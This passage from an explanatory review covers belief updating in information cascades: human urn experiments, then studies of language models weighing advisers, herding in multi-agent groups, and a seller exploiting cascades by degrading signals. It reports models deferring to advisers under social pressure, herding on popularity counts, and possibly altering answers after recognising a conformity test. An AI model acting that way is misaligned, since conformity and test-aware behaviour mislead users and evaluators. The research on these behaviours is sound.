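| Bayes' rule | 84% | 50% |
| Prior given half its weight | 78% | 40% |
| Pattern in the experiment | about 84% | below 50% |

Underweighting the prior by a constant amount would pull the answer down in both cases, but participants' answers were off in only one. Consistent doubt about the other person doesn't explain this either, because it should have made a participant less than 70% sure to begin with. Once she has settled on 70%, her signal should have its normal weight whichever way it points.

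De Filippis and colleagues suggest that participants have no settled view of how rational the other person is. When their own signal contradicts that person's choice, they conclude that the person made a mistake, but when it confirms the choice, they don't question it. On this account, people's doubt about others isn't fully justified, because it depends on whether the others agree with them.

Researchers can also separate the explanations by letting people see one another's signals, so that no one has to trust other people's reasoning. The urn experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which used signals that were right 60% of the time, did this in one of its four conditions. If participants favour their own signals as much in that condition as when they see only each other's guesses, doubt about other people's reasoning can't be the cause.

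### People who ignored their own signal

People don't always favour their own signal. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020), in *Beliefs about Others*, had students guess the colour of another person's ball. The computer chose either a dark urn, with two dark balls and one light one, or a light urn, with two light balls and one dark one. A student saw one ball from the urn (her "type"). The ball was put back, and another participant got a ball from the same urn.

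If the two urns are equally likely and the student's ball is dark, the urn is dark with a probability of 2/3. The chance that the other ball is dark too is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

or 56%, so she should always guess her own colour. The 116 students in the first version did so 76% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. When asked for the probability, about 70% of them said 50%, as if their own ball had told them nothing. The other versions had 112 students between them, and in the experiment as a whole between 50% and 70% of participants relied only on the prior.

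The students did even worse when the prior favoured the other colour. When the urn had a 5/8 chance of being dark and a student was holding a light ball, the other ball was still slightly more likely to be light (52%), but students guessed light only 36% of the time. With a prize of 6 euros, this mistake lowered the expected payment by only about 18 cents, even if the computer chose that round for payment.

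Fehrler and colleagues tried several ways to make students notice what they could learn from their ball. They demonstrated the draws with real balls and bags, showed students several balls from the same urn, and had them write down their reasoning. None of these changed later guesses much. Asking for probabilities helped a little, raising the share of correct guesses by 5 to 8 percentage points when the urns were equally likely. Some students explained that putting the ball back left everything as it was before. This restored the urn's contents, but the students now had evidence about which urn it was.

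In the version with real balls and a different payment rule for stated probabilities, fewer than one in five students said 50% when asked about the urn, but 41% still said 50% when asked about the other person's ball. So some of them had learned about the urn from their own ball but did not use this to predict the other person's. Unlike participants in a cascade experiment, the students saw nobody else's choices and had to predict another draw instead of judging which urn the balls came from, so their neglect of the signal is compatible with people relying too much on their own signals in cascades.

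### Models with a signal and a panel of advisers

Researchers have adapted the cascade design for language models. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and eight models from 2025: o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3 235B. All nine models were prompted to reason step by step before answering.

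Each model played a lawyer, a doctor or an investment analyst. It had one private signal, such as a symptom, and heard the verdicts of one to three advisers, described as humans or AIs. The prior was 50%, and each verdict was as reliable as the private signal. The table gives the average weights, where 1 is correct, and the reliability each weight implies.

| Case | True reliability | Weight on private signal | Weight on an adviser | Private signal treated as | Adviser treated as |
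|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

The models favoured their own signal, as people usually do, only in the investment case. In the legal case they gave an adviser almost twice as much weight as their own signal. The study attributes this to something like social pressure, which it says dominates when the evidence is very uncertain. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no real difference.

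The effect is small in terms of probability, since the models treated a 55% adviser as a 58% one. People also overrate signals this weak, with a weight of about 1.3 in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. A general tendency to overrate weak signals can't fully explain the effect, because the models underrated a private signal of the same strength. The study used a different story for each level of reliability, so it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a legal setting. The other two cases suggest that the story matters. Their reliabilities are nearly the same, yet the models favoured advisers in one and their own signal in the other.

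When one adviser contradicted the private signal, the models followed the signal 40% of the time in the legal case, 54% in the medical case and 61% in the investment case. The posterior in this situation is exactly 50%, so neither choice is a mistake. When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it at least 85% of the time on average, and their average confidence was within about 7 points of the correct posterior.

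The task was also easier than a real cascade. The prompt stated how reliable each verdict would be without any other information, so the models didn't have to work out which advisers had followed the others. A model that did well on this task could still treat ten guesses in a cascade as ten separate signals.

Arghal and colleagues came closer to the original design with EXAONE Deep 32B, a 2025 model from LG that uses extended reasoning. In their simulation, it played a series of car buyers. Each buyer saw the earlier buyers' decisions and a private message about the car, then stated a probability that the car was good and decided whether to buy it. The model reacted too little to signals that agreed with its current belief and too much to signals that contradicted it. It therefore needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before it ignored its own signal.

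This only partly resembles the human result of De Filippis and colleagues. People gave confirming signals about the right weight, while EXAONE gave them too little. Base-rate neglect predicts errors in both directions, as the second row of the earlier table on ways of updating shows. However, Arghal and colleagues don't quantify the pattern, and it comes from a single model. The prompt they print for the buyers contains the message but no figure for its reliability, so the model may have had to estimate the reliability itself in the simulation. The adviser study can't confirm or contradict the asymmetry, because it estimated one weight for each source, whether or not the sources agreed.

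EXAONE seems to have acted on the probabilities it stated. It nearly always bought when its stated probability was above 50% and declined when it was below.

Arghal and colleagues also studied how someone who controls the private signals could exploit a cascade. Suppose buyers are 70% sure that a car is good and their signals are right 75% of the time, so each buyer follows her own signal. If the seller lowers the signals' accuracy to slightly less than 70%, every buyer will ignore her signal and buy, even after a bad one. Arghal and colleagues prove that a seller who cares only about sales can gain by making signals less accurate in this way. In their simulations with a bad car, such sellers reduced buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%.

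### Groups of interacting models

Results from groups of models are mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. But it also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts.

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a version of Anderson and Holt's experiment with eight agents and eight rounds. They compared groups that could see earlier choices with groups that could not, using eight models available in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Seeing the history changed the outcome in the same direction as in the human study in 19 of 40 runs, changed it in the opposite direction in 13, and made no difference in 8. A split of 19 to 13 could easily be chance, and the comparison recorded only the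 direction of the effect. Across all thirty simulated experiments in the paper, small changes to the wording of the role instructions greatly changed how often GLM-5.3 reproduced the human results.

The strongest evidence of herding comes from a task with no right answer. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents running on 13 models choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some groups could see how many recommendations each song already had, and their choices shifted away from those of agents who saw no counts. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular songs came first.

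Models with a reasoning phase herded less, and GPT-5 (2025) came close to the human figure when popular songs were listed first. The human groups' choices moved back towards people's independent tastes over time in 15 of 16 cases, while the models' choices did this far less reliably. The comparison is rough, because the people had listened to real recordings of other songs and chosen which to download. There was also no private signal of known reliability, so it is impossible to say how much weight the counts deserved.

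*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that some reported herding is an artefact of the test. In an earlier study, the prompt told a model how many others had chosen each answer. Advanced models identified this as a classic conformity experiment, which may have affected their answers. When the agents instead shared their views in a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some set-ups disappeared. But a discussion also makes it harder to tell how many agents hold each view, which may partly explain the drop.
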